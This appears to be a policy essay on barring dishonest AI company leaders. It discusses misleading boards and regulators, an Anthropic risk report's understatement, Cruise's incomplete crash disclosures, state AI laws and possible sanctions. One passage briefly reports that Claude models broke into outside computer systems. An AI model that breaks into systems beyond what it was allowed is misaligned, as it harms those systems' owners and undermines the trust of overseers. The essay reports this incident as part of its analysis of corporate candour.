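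Embedded evaluators make it riskier for a leader to lie, but overseers still have to rely on what the leader tells them. They would rely on it less if a law guaranteed the evaluators' access. Even then, overseers would need the leader to be honest with the evaluators, so a leader who misled them, knowing that the board or a regulator would rely on their findings, should be treated as having misled the board or regulator.

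### An understatement that need not be deceit

METR also compared the public and private versions of the *Risk Report* (2026), which Anthropic published in August. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but it also said, "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

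The difference matters because Anthropic's own safety policy sets its threshold for dramatic acceleration at a factor of two. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version. She thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

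METR was more cautious about the models Anthropic had in July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

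The omission was material because readers of the public version would not have known how close Anthropic might be to its own limit. Someone at the company knew about the uncertainty and left it out, and Anthropic had a reason to prefer the lower-sounding description.

But the evidence of deceit is weak. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was a fair summary of Anthropic's central estimate. The company also gave the private version to an evaluator whose conclusions it did not control, which it probably would not have done if it wanted to keep that version secret. The rate is also hard to measure. METR said that it would not have been surprised by a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the old one, and its own team was not unanimous.

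A case over this statement would probably fail at the FCC for lack of intent. In Britain, the FCA would have to show that a particular person saw that the wording might mislead and unreasonably took the risk. The statement was also addressed to the public rather than to an overseer. If Anthropic's directors had read the private version, they would have known what the public did not.

When a report reaches a reasonable conclusion on thin evidence, a sensible response is correction rather than exclusion. METR (2026) found roughly this flaw in the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report.

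After its Claude models had broken into outside computer systems, Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of "misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later backed away from this claim, according to a list of criticisms by Nathan Calvin reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The letter offered an interpretation, which is harder to call a lie than a false statement of fact, and the correction counts in Anthropic's favor. RKO, by contrast, never corrected its January reply to the FCC.

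### Four difficult leaders

Suppose a chief executive tells her board that a new model has a one-in-fifty chance of helping someone make a biological weapon, and recommends releasing it anyway. A candor bar would not disqualify her, because the directors know the risk and can reject the release.

One objection to a candor bar is that it would exclude a leader who lies but keep one who openly takes reckless risks. Other rules could cover the second leader. Safety law could forbid a dangerous release, and a fit and proper test could find her judgment too poor for the job. Her case does show that candor achieves little if the board hears about every danger and stops none of them.

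Another chief executive tests her models more thoroughly than anyone requires, but gives the board vague answers because she thinks directors meddle and leak. If she knowingly leaves them with a false picture, the bar could apply to her despite her excellent safety record. Applying it this way would sometimes remove a leader who had done no harm. But a careless chief executive could give the same answers, and the directors would have no way to tell the two apart.

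Boards and regulators should tell an evasive AI leader precisely what to report before they exclude her, because excluding her without a clear instruction would be too harsh. If she keeps evading after that, she can no longer say that she misunderstood what they wanted.

A leader who deceives the board for the sake of safety is a more sympathetic case. Her directors, worried about sales, might order her to switch off a filter that stops a model from giving advice on biological weapons. She might tell them she has done it but leave the filter on. If they have underestimated the danger, she may save many lives.

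An agent's duty to inform has an exception for facts the agent cannot reveal without breaking a superior duty. Her defenders might cite it, but it excuses only silence, and she lied. A leader hiding a danger could also use the same justification, that the directors would make the wrong decision if they knew.

Instead of misleading the board, she could have refused openly, resigned, or told a regulator that the filter was still on and why. A regulator with authority could then have decided between her and the board. Where no such regulator exists, her refusal might lead only to a more obedient successor. A candor bar should allow exclusion rather than require it, so that a tribunal can find that she misled the board and still decide that she is fit to lead.

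The last leader delays telling her board something for security reasons. She learns that hackers may be reading the directors' email, so she tells the chair in person that there is something she cannot yet put in writing, and she briefs the whole board a week later. She withheld information for a week but misled nobody, because the chair knew she was withholding something and could ask about it.

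One such dispute was under way in December 2026. Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and science, had asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. On December 4, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, saying that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify.

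Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. He accepted the case for not publishing the material but argued that Anthropic could still show it to his committee in confidence, and he asked for a copy by December 11.

Whoever is right, an open refusal does not deceive the committee, which knows what it has not been given. The committee also does not decide who runs Anthropic, and Byrne's argument would be stronger coming from a regulator with that power. A British bank could not refuse to give the FCA a document merely because competitors would like to read it, since the FCA's examples of good reasons for withholding information do not include commercial sensitivity. If Anthropic answered to such a regulator, its worry about leaks would be a reason to insist on secure handling rather than to refuse.

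### Misleading investors

Some chief executives have also misled investors. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, is the most prominent AI leader with a court finding of this kind against him. A jury found that he had defrauded Twitter's investors during his $44 billion purchase of the company, and he asked the judge to throw out the verdict. In June 2026, the judge had not yet ruled on that request but said it was "readily apparent" that Musk was liable for two false statements that were material to the trading public, according to Law360's *Musk Fights Uphill To Toss Fraud Verdict Of Twitter Buyout*.

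If a verdict like this is upheld, it is better evidence of dishonesty than anything in the public record about Altman and his board, because a jury heard both sides and decided the question. It arguably bears on fitness to lead an AI company, since a person willing to mislead thousands of shareholders may also be willing to mislead a regulator.

The case against is that Twitter's investors did not oversee Musk, who was buying the company. Investors can also sue for their losses, and the SEC can seek to keep a person from running a public company, as it did with Easterbrook. If deceiving investors triggered a candor bar, it would be hard to explain why deceiving customers or a business partner did not, and the bar would become a general test of honesty.

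A finding of investor fraud should therefore not trigger the bar by itself, but a tribunal should consider it when judging someone who has misled an overseer. The FCA's guidance on fitness is broad enough to allow dishonesty in any setting to be considered this way. A false securities filing is different because it goes to the SEC as well as to investors. Anthropic's statement about its safety threshold appeared in a securities filing, so a false statement there could mislead a regulator about safety and shareholders about the business.

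### Whether exclusion is proportionate

People can accept a candor bar even if they disagree about how much harm a misled overseer could allow. Mowshowitz thinks that if AI systems soon begin to improve themselves with little human help, everyone will probably die. Others expect AI to be much like earlier technologies. The Upper Tribunal upheld Staley's ban because his conduct could have damaged confidence in the financial system, and an AI company whose models run inside hospitals, banks and armies could do at least that much damage.

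A bar also has to be compared with the alternative, which is another leader who might mislead people too. Suppose that a person with a proven deception has a probability *q* of misleading an overseer again, and that a replacement has a probability *b* of doing so. Another deception would do harm *D*, and excluding the person costs *K*, which includes the damage to their career and the loss to the company. Exclusion is worthwhile if

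(*q* − *b*)*D* > *K*.

If *q* is 15 percent and *b* is 3 percent, exclusion prevents a deception in 12 cases out of 100, so it is worthwhile only if a deception does more than about eight times as much harm as excluding the leader. The percentages are hypothetical, but the ratio helps explain why people disagree. Someone who thinks a false safety report could lead to a catastrophe will think a deception easily does that much harm, whereas someone who thinks AI is ordinary software may not.

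High stakes do not always favor exclusion, because they can also raise *K*. If the person is unusually careful about safety and the likely successor is reckless, removing them could be more dangerous than keeping them. This is another reason to leave the decision to a tribunal that can consider each case.

### Political misuse

A government could use a candor bar against leaders it dislikes. Broadcasters' recent experience is a warning, though they need licenses that a regulator can withhold and American AI companies do not.

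On May 28, 2026, the FCC (2026) issued a notice reminding broadcasters that they must serve the public interest. The agency cited its existing ban on "news distortion", listed character among the things it considers in licensing, and noted that it had ordered all of ABC's stations to apply early for renewal. It said it would not hesitate to give the privilege of a license to someone else who would fulfill that duty.

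Before the FCC's notice to broadcasters, critics including Democrats in Congress and former FCC officials had accused its chair, Brendan Carr, of trying to discourage coverage critical of the Trump administration, according to TV Technology's *FCC Reminds Broadcasters of Their Public Interest Obligations*. FCC commissioner Anna Gomez responded to the notice that the public interest "does not mean this administration's interests" and urged broadcasters to ignore the threats. Carr, in a post about the notice, repeated its argument that broadcasters are trustees of a valuable public resource.

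A candor bar for AI leaders would have to rest on the risks of AI and the need for accurate information about them. The FCC's argument for broadcasters would not work for AI companies because they don't receive a public frequency. The FCC reasons that the airwaves are scarce and that the government gives a station free, exclusive use of a frequency, so it can ask for something in return.

A candor bar would be harder to abuse than a duty to serve the public interest, which can mean almost anything. Evidence can settle whether a chief executive knowingly gave a regulator a false test result. But an official could hurt a company without winning the case, because a long investigation costs money and frightens investors. Anyone who has made hundreds of statements to regulators has probably made a few mistakes that a hostile official could call lies.

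AI companies have reason to worry about this. In June 2026 the administration forced Anthropic to take two models offline. Citing what White House officials had told Axios, Mike Masnick alleged in Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026) that an old grudge of President Trump's was behind the decision. This is a critic's interpretation, and no court has confirmed it. But a government with power over who leads AI companies could also use it to influence what their models tell hundreds of millions of people.

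Officials could also misuse the bar by ignoring it. A government that depends on an AI company, or likes its chief executive, might not investigate a serious lie. An independent tribunal would protect leaders from persecution, as one protected Stuart Forsyth from the British regulators' findings on his integrity. But it would do little about favoritism, because tribunals are much better at stopping bad cases than at starting good ones that officials have decided not to bring.

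### Whether leaders would say less

A leader who could lose a career over a misleading statement may decide to make fewer statements. The earlier condition for speaking up, *A* + *pF* > *C*, assumed that honest reports carry no risk of punishment. Suppose instead that an overseer mistakes an honest report for deceit with probability *e* and imposes the same penalty *F*. The chief executive will then speak up if

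*A* + (*p* − *e*)*F* > *C*.

A harsher penalty therefore encourages candor only if *p* is greater than *e*, meaning that silence is more likely to be punished than an honest report. With advice worth 2, closer control worth −5 and a one-in-ten chance that the board discovers silence, the penalty has to exceed 30 if overseers never punish honest reports, and 60 if they wrongly punish one in twenty. If they wrongly punish one in ten, no penalty is large enough. Above that rate, a harsher penalty makes silence more attractive.

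Anthropic's August report shows the kind of disclosure that could be lost. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report disclosed that the company had left the filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. It also included criticism by Claude, Anthropic's own model, that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz was grateful for alarming information that he thought the company did not have to share.

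If the bar could apply to any error in a document like that, Anthropic's lawyers would have good reason to recommend a shorter document. Requiring proof of dishonesty or recklessness, as the British integrity rule does, keeps *e* low, and so does giving credit for prompt corrections.

A low *e* is not enough if overseers rarely discover what leaders leave out. Embedded evaluators raise *p* because they may find something the chief executive omitted. A legal duty to report the most important facts would also help, because leaders could no longer avoid all risk by saying nothing. With both the evaluators and the duty in place, a severe penalty is less likely to make leaders secretive, though they would probably still write more cautiously and leave more of the drafting to lawyers.

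### When employees and investors back the leader

OpenAI's board could not keep Altman out in 2023 once most of his employees had threatened to leave with him. Anyone who tried to enforce a candor bar against a popular leader could face the same pressure.

A regulator would have one advantage over OpenAI's board. The employees' threat to resign was powerful partly because they could follow Altman to Microsoft, and an industry-wide bar could have stopped him from leading a similar AI effort there. Employees could still resign in protest, but that would not get them their leader back.

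A tribunal would also publish its evidence. OpenAI's directors were asking people to risk their jobs and shares over an accusation the directors had not explained. A detailed finding would persuade some employees and give the company time to prepare a successor. Staley left Barclays years before his ban took effect, and the bank continued to operate without him.

A regulator can ignore a petition from employees more easily than pressure from investors. Investors may have bought into a company largely because of who runs it, and they can tell the government that removing the leader would give China an advantage or wipe out people's pensions. A finance minister might then call the regulator. If the regulator gave way, other leaders would learn that they could mislead it as long as they were valuable enough.

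A bar would also remove a person from a job more easily than it would end their influence. A founder who had to step down could keep a large shareholding, suggest a successor and go on advising old colleagues by phone. The FCC faced a similar problem in El Paso, where its staff suspect that the prospective buyer was running the stations before anyone had approved the sale. A bar would achieve little unless the regulator could find out who was really in charge, which would again depend partly on what the company's leaders told it.

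## What a legal candor test for AI leaders would require

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that forbid AI developers from misleading people about catastrophic risks. None of these laws tests whether a company's leaders are fit for their jobs, but a legislature could build on them to create such a test.

### False statements under current AI laws

California's SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are those that train a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* bars them from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk covers events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A large frontier developer, one with annual revenue above $500 million, also may not misstate whether it is following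 its own published safety framework.

California's law exempts a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. An honest but careless statement can therefore violate the law, and the state does not have to show that the developer meant to deceive anyone. That is a lower threshold than the FCA's recklessness standard or the FCC's intent-to-deceive standard. Late amendments added the exemption and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a California Assembly analysis.

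New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. An earlier version barred developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements "or omissions" in documents they produced under the act, according to the National Law Review. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), drops both terms and follows California's wording. Removing "knowingly" makes the rule easier to break. A half-truth can still be misleading without the word "omissions", but a developer that says nothing is safer. The same amendment cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains.

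Illinois adopted the same rule in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. The European Union's AI Act deals more narrowly with what companies tell the authorities. Article 99 sets fines for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when they ask for it, and Article 101 does the same for developers of general-purpose models, who answer to the European Commission.

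| Law | Who can be fined | State of mind | Maximum fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Large frontier developers | No intent needed; good-faith and reasonable statements are exempt | $1 million per violation | January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 1, 2027 |
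| EU AI Act, Article 99 | Providers and users of regulated AI systems, among others | No intent needed, but it affects the size of the fine | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, usually whichever is higher | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Providers of general-purpose models | Intent or negligence | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2, 2026 |

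A $1 million fine is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers. Smaller frontier developers are also forbidden to lie about catastrophic risk, but the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026) impose fines only on large developers.

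None of these laws punishes a chief executive for the company's false statement. Illinois defines a "person" to include an individual, but this matters only if the developer is an individual. The state rules also cover what a developer says, and a chief executive who deceives her own directors is misleading the company and not obviously speaking for it.

Other laws do apply to individuals. Under a general federal statute, anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to the US government can go to prison for up to five years. That covers a lie to a federal agency about a safety test, but not a lie to a board.

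### Proposals for personal accountability

California nearly made AI executives sign their companies' safety claims. SB 1047, a 2024 bill, at first required a chief technology officer or someone more senior to certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company was complying with its rules. Legislators dropped the perjury penalty but kept the signature requirement, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The requirement resembles one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes chief executives of American public companies personally certify their financial reports.

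Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 goes further for internet companies. Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require a company to name a senior manager responsible for answering a demand for information. If the company commits an offense, such as knowingly or recklessly giving a false answer, a named manager who failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent it can also be guilty.

Altman told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to withdraw the license from developers that broke safety standards. His proposal covered companies and their models but did not address who should run the companies.

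Three proposals in Congress in December 2026, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, also focus on models and companies. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to "The strongest AI bills yet", an article in the publication Transformer. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies. None of these powers depends on who leads the company, but a regulator that must approve each model could consider whether it can believe the applicant, as the FCC does.

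### What Cruise told its regulators

Cruise, a driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, shows what can happen when a technology company that needs a permit fails to tell its regulators something important. On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car pulled over to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

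More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next morning, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. Cruise planned to show officials a 45-second video and answer their questions. But the internet connection was poor, and when the video froze or went blank, nobody from Cruise described what the officials had missed.

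| Agency | What it learned on October 3 | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | The video failed in the meeting; Cruise sent a copy that afternoon, but its written report left out the dragging | Cruise corrected the written account on November 3 |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Officials left the meeting unaware of the dragging | The DMV heard about it from another agency; Cruise uploaded the full video on October 13 |
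| California Public Utilities Commission | A Cruise employee telephoned but did not mention the dragging | Cruise sent the video on October 19, with a written account that still left out the dragging |
| San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments | The video worked; officials asked about the movement and Cruise confirmed it | They had the facts the same day |

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits on October 24, twenty-two days after the crash. It considered the cars unsafe, and it gave Cruise's silence as a separate reason because the omission had made it harder for the DMV to judge their safety. At a meeting the week before, a California Highway Patrol official had told Cruise that it had an "affirmative duty" to volunteer such facts.

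The utilities commission ordered Cruise to explain why it should not be penalized for giving incomplete information and making misleading public comments. Cruise first offered $75,000, then agreed to the maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the fifteen days it withheld information (Claims Journal, 2024). NHTSA fined it $1.5 million, according to the radio station KSFO.

Cruise had a paralegal handle its written reports to NHTSA. The form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal said he did not know about the dragging when he filed the first report, but the deputy general counsel, who had to approve the draft, did. The second report, a week later, listed no updates, and apparently no lawyer read it before it was filed. Cruise disclosed the dragging in the third report after General Motors pressed it to, although one Cruise lawyer still thought this was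 unnecessary.

Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead them. It gave weight to the fact that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video the same day, which a company trying to hide the dragging would have been unlikely to do. Contrary evidence included second-hand accounts of an employee saying "we dodged a bullet" because the DMV had not noticed.

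The review had limits as evidence. The lawyers did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a law professor who studies automated driving, points out that General Motors was a client of the firm, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors.

In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the agency's investigation. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* describes an agreement that required Cruise to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report on its compliance for three years. Prosecutors would not pursue the charge if Cruise complied with the agreement.

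Cruise's admission of intent is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion. This may be partly because Cruise admitted to a false written report, while the law firm based its finding largely on what employees tried to show officials in meetings. Companies also settle criminal cases to avoid a trial. But the agreement did not publicly identify anyone who had the intent, and a tribunal deciding whether to bar someone would have to find that this particular person knew the report was misleading.

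Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November 2023. Nine others left in December, including leaders of the legal and government affairs teams, and its chief product officer and head of communications also left, according to Cruise. Employees told Quinn Emanuel that on the night of the crash, before Cruise learned of the dragging, Vogt had wanted to show a four-second clip of the human driver's collision. He later told a colleague he was struggling with the fact that his staff had not volunteered the information to the DMV. Prosecutors charged only the company, and no tribunal has found that Vogt misled anyone. He helped found a robotics company in 2024.

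Because Cruise operated under a permit, the DMV could act within weeks, whereas Staley's ban took almost six years. But suspending the permit stopped the whole service in California, including the work of employees who had nothing to do with the briefings, and did not affect where any of the departing leaders worked next.

### Officer and director bars

American securities law already lets a federal court bar a person from serving as an officer or director of any public company, for a fixed time or for life, if they have broken the main anti-fraud rules and their conduct shows they are unfit. Since 2002 the SEC has also been able to impose such bars in its own proceedings. Courts have considered how serious the fraud was, whether the person had done it before, what position they held, what they knew, how much they stood to gain and how likely they were to do it again.

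These questions would suit a candor test for AI leaders, but the existing bar is meant to protect investors. A chief executive who deceives only her directors about a safety test has not necessarily defrauded anyone who bought or sold shares. A barred executive can also still run a private company. In March 2018 Elizabeth Holmes, founder of the private blood-testing company Theranos, settled SEC fraud charges without admitting or denying them and accepted a ten-year bar. She remained chief executive until June, when federal prosecutors announced criminal charges against her. A jury later convicted her of defrauding investors.

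An AI developer that sells shares to the public would come under the SEC's rules, but one that stays private would not face an officer bar, even if its models were just as dangerous.

### Which companies and which roles

A candor bar should apply to companies based on how much computing they use to train their models, rather than on the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws. Under a revenue threshold, a barred founder could start a new laboratory, raise billions from investors and train a powerful model before earning anything. A computing threshold would, however, cover some small companies that find the paperwork expensive.

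Within each company, the test has to cover not only the chief executive, who could otherwise let someone else do the misleading, but also directors, the heads of research and safety, and whoever is responsible for reporting to regulators. Cruise's experience is also a reason to make one senior person answerable for each required report. Its chief legal officer had not read its first two reports, and a rule that punished only the person who filed them would have punished the paralegal.

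A signature requirement would make executives vouch for facts they cannot check themselves. Some would demand layers of written assurance from their staff, which would slow reporting, and a company might appoint someone mainly to take the blame. Making the signatory responsible for taking reasonable steps, rather than for every error, would reduce these risks.

A regulator could catch a barred founder who keeps control through shares by checking the ownership lists that New York and Illinois already require from large developers before they can operate. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a privately held company to name everyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The lists would not reveal informal influence.

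### A company license or a personal registration

A company license gives a regulator the most leverage, because the company cannot operate without one. That leverage is hard to use against an AI developer whose models are used in hospitals and banks. Withdrawing its license over one executive's lie could hurt thousands of customers. Since everyone would know this, the threat might not be credible.

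Personal registration lets the regulator remove an individual without shutting down the company. Requiring advance approval, as Britain does for the heads of banks, would catch some unsuitable people before they could do harm. But it would delay appointments and give officials a say in all of them, even when nobody has raised a concern, and a government could misuse that power.

A less burdensome arrangement would let anyone lead an AI company unless a tribunal had barred them. Large developers could add the names of their senior leaders to the disclosure statements they must file in New York and Illinois from January 2027, and the law could forbid a barred person from holding any of the listed roles. The regulator would not have to vet people it had no reason to suspect. But it could act only after someone had misled an overseer, which might be too late if the first lie concerned a dangerous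 model.

New York may be the easiest state to try such a test. Its AI office is part of the Department of Financial Services, which already expects the banks it supervises to check the character and fitness of their directors and senior officers. But someone banned in New York could still run an AI laboratory in California, so a national rule would work better.

### Who decides, and on what proof

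The body that investigates a leader should not also make the final decision. Under the state AI laws, only the attorney general can sue over a false statement, and a court decides the case. But state attorneys general are usually elected, and they may gain politically from attacking a famous executive or leaving a popular one alone. An independent agency could bring the cases instead, with a court or tribunal hearing the evidence afresh.

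In the United States, the Constitution may also require a jury for part of the case. The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) that people accused of fraud by the SEC have a right to a jury trial if the agency seeks a fine. Barring someone from leading an AI company without also fining them might not require a jury, since the Court said in *WOKO* that refusing a license was not a punishment. But *WOKO* concerned a radio station, and a judge might consider it a punishment to end someone's career.

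The accused leader should receive the exact statement or omission in dispute, the documents that show what they knew, and a chance to question witnesses. Cruise's case shows why, because two people on the same call gave conflicting accounts and nobody settled which was right. The utilities commission's analyst stated under oath that the Cruise employee who called her had not offered to show the video. He said he had, and messages that Cruise staff exchanged before the dispute partly supported his account. Quinn Emanuel also could not establish for certain which video Cruise had played for the DMV.

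Regulators could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring companies to confirm every important oral briefing in writing within a day or two, and boards could require the same for safety briefings. This would add paperwork, but it would also protect honest executives from a director's or official's faulty memory.

The ordinary civil standard of proof, more likely than not, is probably too low for excluding someone from an industry. American courts also use a higher standard, clear and convincing evidence, which would suit a long ban. The higher standard would let more deceivers keep their jobs, especially those who avoided leaving evidence in emails. A lower standard could still apply to fines and orders to correct a statement, where a mistake does less damage.

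### Whether recklessness should be enough

A bar that required proof of intent to deceive would miss leaders who suspect that a regulator has been misled and choose not to find out, while one that required only carelessness could end the career of someone who misread a spreadsheet. Recklessness is a standard between the two, and Cruise's meetings show how it might work. If an executive knew about the dragging, saw the video freeze before that point, realized that the officials might have missed it, and said nothing, that would probably be reckless. The paralegal, by his own account, knew nothing of the dragging, so he could at most have been careless.

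Leaders who fear that a tribunal will infer recklessness from what they knew may put less in writing or avoid learning awkward facts. The law could discourage this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, though it is hard to tell whether a chief executive avoided bad news or her staff kept it from her.

The state laws can keep their lower threshold for companies. A company that makes an unreasonable statement about catastrophic risk should correct it and perhaps pay a fine, even if nobody there deserves a ban.

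### Sanctions that can end

A tribunal whose only sanction was a lifetime ban would hesitate to use it, so it should have a range of sanctions. The lightest would be an order to correct the statement and a personal fine. A heavier one could require someone else to approve what the leader tells regulators for a set period. The SEC's 2018 settlement with Elon Musk over his tweets about taking Tesla private is a rough precedent. The agency had asked a court to bar him from leading public companies. Under the settlement, he paid a $20 million fine and gave up the chairmanship for three years, and Tesla agreed to oversee his communications. He stayed on as chief executive and neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

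A five-year ban with a review at the end seems a reasonable starting point for serious deception. Financial advisers with a misconduct record become less likely to offend again as the years pass, and a person who can hope to return has a reason to cooperate. But someone can wait out a fixed ban, and AI changes so fast that five years away may amount to permanent exclusion. Repeated deception, or one lie that puts many lives at risk, could justify a ban with no end date.

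Fines on companies need to be larger to deter anyone. If a developer has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, a maximum fine of $1 million costs it $100,000 on average, which is trivial compared with the revenue from releasing a model a month early. The European limits, which rise with turnover, suit companies of this size better.

### Protection for people who correct mistakes

A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an article on the forum LessWrong, argued that the law's rule against false statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all, for instance in interviews. The reports that the law requires limit how much a company can leave unsaid, but nothing requires executives to speak frankly in interviews.

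A legal candor test would work better if it protected prompt corrections. Illinois does this in a small way for its disclosure statements, where a company can be fined $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to correct a false statement quickly, although at this rate leaving one uncorrected for a year would cost only $365,000. Illinois also lets developers amend their reports of safety incidents as they learn more.

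The test should fully protect only leaders who correct an honest mistake before the overseer discovers it. Otherwise a leader could lie, watch for signs of an investigation and confess just in time. A leader who admits a deliberate lie might still deserve a lighter sanction, because the overseer gets accurate information sooner, but if the sanction is too light, lying becomes worth the risk.

A correction also has to be explicit. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours but left its written report wrong for a month. An official who relied on the report could have missed that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A company should not be able to correct a false statement by attaching a file that contradicts it.

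### Reporting why a leader left

In British finance, former employers pass on what they know about a person through regulatory references. Before a bank appoints a senior manager, it must ask the person's employers from the past six years for a reference. They must disclose breaches of the conduct rules and anything else relevant to the person's fitness, and the six-year limit doesn't apply to serious misconduct. If a former employer later learns something that would have changed its reference, it must send an update. It also cannot sign a settlement that promises to keep such facts quiet.

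The FCA expects references to be accurate, fair and based on documented facts. The employee should normally have had a chance to comment on the allegations, though not necessarily to see the reference.

References alone would not have been enough in Altman's case, because he returned to the company that had dismissed him, so no new employer needed to ask for them. Many AI leaders also start their own companies. A board that removes a leader over candor should therefore also have to send the regulator its reasons and evidence, in confidence and within a few weeks. The leader should be able to file a reply, and the regulator should treat the report as grounds for an inquiry rather than as a finding.

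The duty would need to cover resignations too, or boards would arrange for leaders to resign. Some directors would still write bland reports to avoid a lawsuit, and others might keep a chief executive they distrust because removing her would start an investigation. Legal protection for honest reports would ease the fear of being sued, and a penalty for leaving out known misconduct would discourage bland reports. A board that does not want to lose its chief executive could still ask her few questions and so have little to report.
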